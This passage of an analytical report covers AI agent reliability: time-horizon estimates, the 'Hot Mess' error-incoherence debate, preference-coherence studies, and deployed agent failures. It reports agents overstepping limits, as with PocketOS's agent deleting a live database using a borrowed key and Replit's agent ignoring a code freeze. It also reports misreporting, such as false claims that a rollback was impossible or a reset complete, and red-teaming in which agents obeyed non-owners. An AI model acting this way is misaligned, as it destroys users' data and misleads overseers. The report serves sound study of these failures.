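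Putting *p* = 0.99 into the formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. METR publishes no such figure because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result, since a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred tasks. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. If GPT-5 instead ran a constant risk of failure for each minute of task length, the same 50% horizon would imply a 99% horizon of two minutes, four times as long.

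The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That pattern may have changed in 2026. Early estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, a ratio of about 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. A widening ratio would mean that the length of tasks AI can sometimes do is growing faster than the length of tasks it can do reliably. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed the divergence and suspected it came from noise in the 50% figures.

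Time-horizon estimates are very noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that a later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. It has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

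The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

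Horizons appear to be far shorter in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about agents' work inside the companies. The METR-style estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

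The size of that gap is uncertain, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style figure from a general index of AI capability. Some of the tasks researchers gave to agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction. METR itself says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

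### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90. On this reasoning, an agent needs very high accuracy at each step before anyone can trust it with long tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand is left uncorrected, and its chance of success rises from 0.37 to 0.90 even though it makes errors just as often. Agents already recover well from failed tool calls, which produce an error message. But an agent that issues a wrong refund gets no such message and has to notice the mistake itself.

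The calculation also assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent. Without these assumptions, the same average accuracy per step can produce very different task success rates. Suppose 1% of all steps go wrong across 100 tasks of 100 steps each. If all the errors fall in one task, the other 99 succeed, but if each task contains exactly one error, they all fail.

METR's results show that the risk of failure varies widely between tasks, with GPT-5 failing some fairly short ones and easily completing some long ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk per minute were constant, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, well above the 25 that METR found.

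This pattern changes what a firm can expect from repeated attempts. If the agent succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, its overall success rate is 50%.

| Five attempts at a task | If every attempt were an independent coin toss | With the pattern of thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All five succeed | 3% | 34% |
| At least one succeeds | 97% | 66% |

The agent is much more dependable on some tasks than a 50% success rate implies, and retrying helps much less. A firm that knew which tasks were in the dependable third could hand them over with little checking. Task length would not identify them, because people took about the same time on all of these tasks. The agent's own confidence would hardly help either if its discrimination were 0.54. Running each task several times would identify most of the mixed third, at several times the cost. Telling the other two thirds apart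 would still require checking the results, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time looks as consistent as one that is always right.

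## Are AI errors consistent or random?

If an AI consistently pursues a wrong goal, its errors should be mostly bias rather than variance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the 2023 "hot mess theory" on several language models by measuring how much of their error is bias and how much is variance. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Critics objected to its conclusions and vocabulary, and the researchers later changed some of the wording.

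### Splitting an error in two

The study splits a model's average error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The researchers calculate error-incoherence for a whole test by adding up the variance on all the questions and dividing the sum by the total error.

The calculation is easiest to follow with squared error. Suppose a model only ever picks one of two options on a question. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. If the model answers wrongly with probability *q*, its average error is 2*q*. Its average answer is (1 − *q*, *q*), and the squared distance from there to the right answer is *q*² + *q*² = 2*q*², which is the bias squared. The rest is variance:

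2*q* − 2*q*² = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Dividing this by the error of 2*q* gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *q*.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is right nine times in ten and always makes the same mistake otherwise, but its error-incoherence is 0.9. When a model improves from the second row to the third, it becomes less variable, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. So a high score means that the model's usual answer is about right and that most of its remaining error comes from occasional departures from that answer, not that the model is erratic.

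### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of downloadable models in several sizes. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The researchers used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for difficult science questions and MMLU for general knowledge. In a third test, SWE-bench, an agent fixes faults in real software and automated unit tests check the result. The researchers also asked safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

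Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples before the question and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. On SWE-bench, they scored every unit test separately. If a unit test fails in a fraction *q* of runs, its error-incoherence is again 1 − *q*.

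Their most robust result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. This held in all the settings they compared, whether they sorted questions by how much reasoning the model wrote or by how many actions it took. The evidence is weaker for the safety questions, because the detailed results leave out question sets with no noticeable trend.

Length partly reflects difficulty, since the models were generally less accurate on questions that took them longer. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

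However, when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model is struggling, rather than evidence that telling it to think for longer makes it erratic.

The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 family, but not for Meta's Llama 3. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. Where their error-incoherence rose, it did so because bias fell faster than variance.

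The researchers also built a toy goal-seeking system. They wrote a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, recorded 20,000 of its paths, and trained small neural networks to predict each next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Here bias reflects how far the average end point is from the bottom of the bowl, and variance reflects how widely the end points scatter. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

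That is suggestive, but the largest of these networks had only 5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. The networks also involved no randomness after the starting point, so their variance came from starting in different places, which isn't the same as failing on one attempt and succeeding on the next.

### Averaging removes only the variance

If a model's answers are independent and each has variance *V*, the average of *E* answers has variance *V*/*E*. The bias does not change, so

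error of the average = bias² + *V*/*E*.

An experiment with o4-mini on GPQA confirmed this. The model answered each question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same.

In the earlier example, averaging nine answers cuts the error from 0.2 to 0.04 for the model that is wrong a tenth of the time, but only from 1.8 to 1.64 for the model that is wrong nine times in ten. Error-incoherence can therefore help a firm decide whether to pay for repeated attempts. But averaging works only if the firm can compare the attempts before acting on any of them. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't return to the starting state and try again.

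### Accidents or wrong goals?

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers give two reasons why more capable systems might still make random errors. First, a language model does not naturally steer toward a target, so developers have to train it to do that as well as to have the right target. Second, small deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. On the first point, they argue that only a tiny share of all possible systems would optimise a fixed goal. A critic replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those anyway. One of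 the researchers accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work for nearly every useful property. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which property they will achieve first.

The inference about accidents also depends on the kind of bias involved. Bias can arise because a model fails to achieve the goal it learned in training, or because that goal differs from the one its developers intended. The study's tasks had clear right answers, so the second kind of bias was probably negligible. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify the training goal badly, this second kind would come to dominate the error as models improve and the other parts of the error shrink.

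Suppose a company trains a refund agent to get high customer ratings, and paying $110 on a $100 claim earns the highest ratings. Early in training, the agent might pay anything from $80 to $140 on such a claim. Further training would remove this variation, and the agent would overpay by $10 every time. For this reason, the researchers think their results make work on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

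### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that error-incoherence has little to do with how well a system reaches its goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 but would hardly ever fail, and RobertM sees no reason why it could not pursue goals contrary to human interests. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would have an error-incoherence of 0.

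A commenter added that varied behavior is sometimes best. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random, so they would look highly incoherent to anyone who counted one move as correct. The study avoids this problem by using tasks with fixed targets. The problem would be harder to avoid in work such as bidding or negotiation, where others can exploit predictable behavior.

One of the researchers replied that the original term, "incoherence", had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper and blog post use "error-incoherence" instead. The researcher also listed two kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

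The second omission matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose an agent spends one run carefully hiding a mistake, then honestly reports the same mistake in the next. This variation raises its error-incoherence, even though everything it did in the first run served a single aim.

In a longer reply, the research team defended the inference itself. It argued that if most of a powerful model's remaining error is variance, any unintended goal the model pursues is less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. That would be safer than one fixed goal shared by every copy. The team added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how that error divides between bias and variance.

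David Johnston, a commenter who defended parts of the study, argued that a system that is very good at achieving goals but has the wrong ones should usually fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures count against the idea that AI is such a system. He still thought the study should be presented as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. That seems about right, since the models in the study were mostly answering exam questions.

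RobertM also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis. They stress in their abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM counts more experiments in which error-incoherence fell or stayed level as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

The research team answered that two of their three lines of evidence show a clear link between intelligence and how incoherent errors are. But those two are the small 2023 opinion survey and the toy optimiser. The third, which is the only one that tested real language models, gave mixed results. RobertM adds that the smallest toy networks missed the minimum because they could not follow the path to it, not because they were optimising for something else. The revised blog post calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent", which is a fairer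 description than the abstract's.

Another critic questioned the result on reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a longer one could support several. Any model's answers would then vary more on long attempts because of the question itself. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

The explanation hardly matters to a firm, because an unusually long attempt is a reason to check the result either way. It matters more for the forecast that AI will fail more erratically as it takes on harder work. If the critic is right, AI might not fail more erratically on long jobs that have only one defensible outcome.

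### Do larger models contradict themselves more?

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the results on model size. The study's main figures use a logarithmic version of error instead of the squared one. When a model picks a single option on each attempt, this version gives approximately

error-incoherence = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *r*),

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and *r* is the share that give the right answer. If the most common answer is right, *m* equals *r* and the score is about 1, however rarely the model errs.

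Graham and colleagues used the study's code to score invented sets of nine answers. The table compares these scores with those from the squared-error formula.

| Right answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Squared version | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With the logarithmic version, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly. This problem mainly affects comparisons between models of different sizes. For Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models, the main multiple-choice results come from asking the model to give each option a probability, though Hägele and colleagues report that asking for a single answer produced similar patterns.

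In both versions, adding up the questions can raise a model's error-incoherence even if the model is no more erratic on any question. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and errs a tenth of the time on five others. In the squared version, its total error is 11 and its variance is 0.9, so its error-incoherence is 0.08. If a larger model always gets the first five right and performs the same on the rest, its total error falls to 1 while its variance stays at 0.9, so its error-incoherence rises to 0.9.

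Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: the overall spread of answers, how often two answers disagree, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families. So on these tests, larger models change their answers less often, and the rise in error-incoherence is not evidence that they behave more erratically.

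This criticism applies less to the result on reasoning length. Models are usually less accurate on questions that take them longer, which should lower error-incoherence, but it rises instead. The exception is o3-mini on SWE-bench, which scored better when it took more actions. It also showed the steepest rise in error-incoherence on that benchmark, so some of that rise may be an arithmetic effect of its higher scores.

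Graham and colleagues also tested newer models for outright contradictions. A coherent agent might vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it is indifferent between the options. To exclude both explanations, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clear-cut answer. In one, someone who has had four beers asks whether it is fine to drive home. Each model answered 20 times, and an AI judge sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely combine. The score is the entropy of the groups:

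*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If all 20 answers are compatible, the score is 0, and if one contradicts the other 19, it is about 0.20. The average for 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, was 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this test is lenient, because developers train models to answer many questions of this kind well. Answers should also vary least when questions are short and have obvious answers, so a model could do well here and still behave erratically over a task of several hours.

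Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did much worse. To study misalignment, researchers often train an ordinary model further on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code without mentioning the flaw. When Graham and colleagues asked one such model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, whose extra training data matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

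Some of this incoherence may come from general damage to the models, since the two least coherent ones also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school arithmetic. But others contradicted themselves without any drop in their arithmetic scores. In a small trial on two models with a political slant, mixing an equal amount of harmless data into the training restored consistency. Experiments on narrowly trained models may therefore be a poor guide to how a coherent agent with a wrong goal would behave.

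### Are models' preferences consistent?

Many of an agent's choices between outcomes have no right answer, so researchers can't measure bias in them, but they can check whether the choices are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

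If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can fit them. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Larger models had fewer cycles, and the largest had them in less than 1% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome. An outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses it over *y* is

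Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in average utility equals the combined spread in the denominator, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems as they grow, including some values that nobody intended, such as placing an AI's existence above human wellbeing.

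The trend has partly held up on newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required them to start each task they chose. With questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences. Most models also avoided tedious work, choosing the shorter of two tasks more often when the tasks were dull.

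However, some weaker models tend to choose whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, and this bias creates cycles. Without the models that had a strong bias, the correlation for Quora questions weakens to −0.60. For professional work tasks it is only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, arguing that a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent anyway. That describes the models fairly, but it means that part of the trend comes from models losing a simple bias toward one position.

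A forced choice can also make indifference look like a preference. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people of different nations. The model chose a neutral option every time they offered one.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. A model that chooses clean water for a village over the reopening of a museum should choose it at least as often when the water supply is also more dependable. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

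| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best, so coherence did not rise steadily with scale in this family. The test is deliberately strict, and a model fails if it chooses a better version even one time fewer in 20. Reasoning helped all three models, which fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence.

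*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, so their findings are compatible. An agent could always rank a quick refund above a slow one and still make random errors in the refund amounts. Preference cycles are rarer in larger models, which is also consistent with the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues, in which larger models changed their answers less often.

Mazeika and colleagues think consistent preferences could lead to goal-directed behavior, while Hägele and colleagues expect failures that serve no stable goal. The first forecast depends on whether the preferences a model shows when asked to choose also influence what it does at other times.

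Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven recent models. The models' choices were again consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Blind AI judges compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low, and picked the former 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

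The models wrote better when directly asked to make an effort. That writing won 76.8% of comparisons with writing produced without the appeal. Writing for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing for no stated cause. So a general aversion to harm, which probably comes from training, affected how well the models wrote, but their own rankings of outcomes did not. These tests covered only single pieces of writing, and the rankings could still matter in a long task where an agent repeatedly chooses what to do next.

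## What do failures of deployed AI agents show?

Researchers who see an agent fail in a test know what it should have done and can rerun the test. When a deployed agent fails, outsiders usually have only the user's account, perhaps part of a log, and the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. Several of the best-known failures became public because a user posted about them on X or Reddit. These failures mostly involve one agent and one user, unlike the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents.

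Four explanations come up again and again when an agent destroys something, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the environment | The agent's log treats live data as a copy, and on reruns the agent stops if the data has a clear "live" label |
| Forgotten instruction | The instruction was missing from the text the model could see, and repeating it just before the action prevents the failure |
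| Putting the task before its limits | The log mentions the limit, and on reruns the agent crosses it only when that is the quickest way to finish |
| Ordinary bad engineering | A person or a simple script with the same access could easily have done the same damage |

More than one of these can be true. A developer who gives an agent credentials that give access to everything has built the system badly, whether or not the agent is wrong about the data.

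### PocketOS and the borrowed key

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) is the founder's account of what the company's coding agent did on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so, it searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. One command, with no confirmation step, deleted the live database and apparently its backups too, in nine seconds.

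The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic makes the model, but another company makes Cursor, which gives the model its tools and some of its instructions. A fault could lie in either the model or Cursor.

Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a "root API token". Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026) describes it as account-scoped, the broadest type. All three descriptions fit a key that was made for a narrow purpose but could do almost anything.

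The main disagreement is whether PocketOS could have made a safer key. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer keys for a single project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process did not make this obvious. Limiting a key by operation seems to have been harder. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau later asked on Railway's forum for a read-only key and learned that there was none. So a staging-only key would have saved the database, but a key for managing the live site's domains could probably still have deleted the live data.

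Crane's post dates from about 30 hours after the deletion, so it is a poor guide to the final damage. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. The backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. However, the OECD's incident tracker entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss".

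It is also less clear than the headlines suggest which instruction the agent broke. One rule it quoted afterwards forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git records versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A careful employee would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to deleting a database, so the agent may have failed to transfer the rule to a new case. Another rule was never to guess, and by its own account the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

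If that account is right, the agent had a wrong belief about the environment. But even if its guess had been correct, it would still have deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, using a key that Crane had made for something else. That looks more like putting the task before its limits. Railway's engineering then made the mistake much worse, because users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard but could not undo one made through the programming interface. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator could rerun the job on a copy with the volume labelled "production" and a note beside the key saying "domains only". If the agent stops at the label, it probably misunderstood the environment the first time, but if it ignores the note, it is putting the task first.

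### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives from a live database, despite a plain instruction to change nothing without permission. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had declared this freeze while building an application with the agent. The agent could still alter the live database because Replit did not then separate it automatically from the one used for development. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two kinds of database.

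It is unclear why the agent ignored the freeze. It wrote that it had "panicked" after a query returned nothing. It might have wrongly concluded that the database was already empty and that overwriting it was harmless. It might also have lost track of the freeze, or put the repair first. The screenshots Lemkin posted don't show which explanation is right. The full text that the model received just before the command would at least show whether the freeze was still in it.

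A case from February 2026 is better evidence of forgetting. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting on her email, but it began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox. Her own diagnosis was that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. This can be tested, since the agent should obey the instruction on a small inbox and lose it on a large one. The case also shows how an early trial can overstate how reliable an agent will be on the job.

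### Live data treated as disposable

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) relays a Reddit post by a developer who was using Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and fix problems in its structure and content. Antipov does not mention the agent breaking any instruction.

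The agent ran a harmless-looking command that used a database tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. The comparison requires a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database. Prisma wiped the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and began rebuilding the tables from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared entirely because the instructions did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. Part of the data was restored from backups and other sources.

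According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test one. The command fits equally well with another explanation, that the agent may have known the database was live but not that Prisma empties any database it receives as a shadow. A large "live" label would help prevent a repeat in the first case but not in the second. The agent's notes from before the command might show which explanation is right, as might asking a fresh copy of the agent, given the same files, what the command would do.

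Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mistake. The agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

The developer in the September 2026 case had been more careful. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a project to repair software that analyses past prices of stock options. The developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test area called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. The developer had wanted about 7,300 of them deleted,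 but the other 48,218 were working files.

The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026). It also damaged the project's Git records. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents, so the usual way of restoring deleted files no longer worked. The agent then told the developer, Craig, to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

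In this case the agent broke an instruction, but it seems to have been trying to follow it. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* explains that the fault lay in a clean-up script the agent had written, which did not recognise the pointers. A script like that makes the same mistake every time it runs on such a folder. The agent may not write an unsafe script every time, though, and an investigator could find out by asking it for twenty scripts and reading them. If nearly all of them lacked a check for the pointers, the agent would have a consistent gap in its knowledge of Windows. If only two or three did, the failure would be erratic. The case rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar reports the agent's deletion of files as an allegation.

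People make such mistakes too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted files from the live database server, thinking he was on a secondary one. The company then found that several of its backup methods were not working. Normally only a few people would have such access, but agents now give similar access to hobbyists, who may not know which commands are dangerous.

### The Swedish television season

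On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. Anonymous sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeated the claim in a headline, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about any AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed.

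TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup, and said that no agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not quite rule out AI involvement. By 19 October, an investigation by TV4 had found no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

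Nobody has identified the supposed agent, its task or any instruction it broke. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, so its explanation does not settle what happened. The server's record of which account issued the deletion would be better evidence. Still, on current evidence the case does not belong on a list of agent failures, and it is more useful as a warning about how such lists are made. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) stated as fact that AI deleted the season, under a subheading that blamed human error. Anyone who counted incidents from the text of such articles would include one that probably never happened.

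### Twenty researchers and six agents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting up agents themselves and keeping the logs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this for two weeks in February 2026 with six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them misbehave.

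The researchers describe eleven cases and count at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

In one test, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but then let slip that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, it offered what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting its whole email account. Natalie approved this, and approved it again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then announced that the reset was complete, but it had disabled only the mail program on its own machine. Ash could no longer read its mail, and the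 secret was still accessible.

A confirmation step did not help here, because the person who confirmed had no authority over the account. A simpler explanation than deception for Ash's false report is that it confused removing its own access to the message with removing the message. A mistaken belief could not explain the report if, for example, Ash had checked the mail server and found the email before announcing that it was gone. Shapira and colleagues describe the agents as able to do parts of a job alone but lacking the self-knowledge to recognise when a job exceeds their competence.

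Some failures were mundane. When an owner asked an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. The owner needed several days of revisions to fix this. The agents also rarely used the features that would have let them work unattended and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead, which does not look much like a system gathering power for a goal of its own.

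Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of agents failing, not for how often they fail, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their set-up also departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which says not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. So the study is good evidence that these failures can happen with real tools and real conversations, but it provides no evidence about how common they are in a well-run firm.

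### Counting incidents

The largest count of failures by deployed AI agents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from Cyera, which sells data security. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system did harm without an attacker. Deletion was the most common kind of serious damage, with 65 cases, nearly all involving coding agents that could run destructive commands without confirmation.

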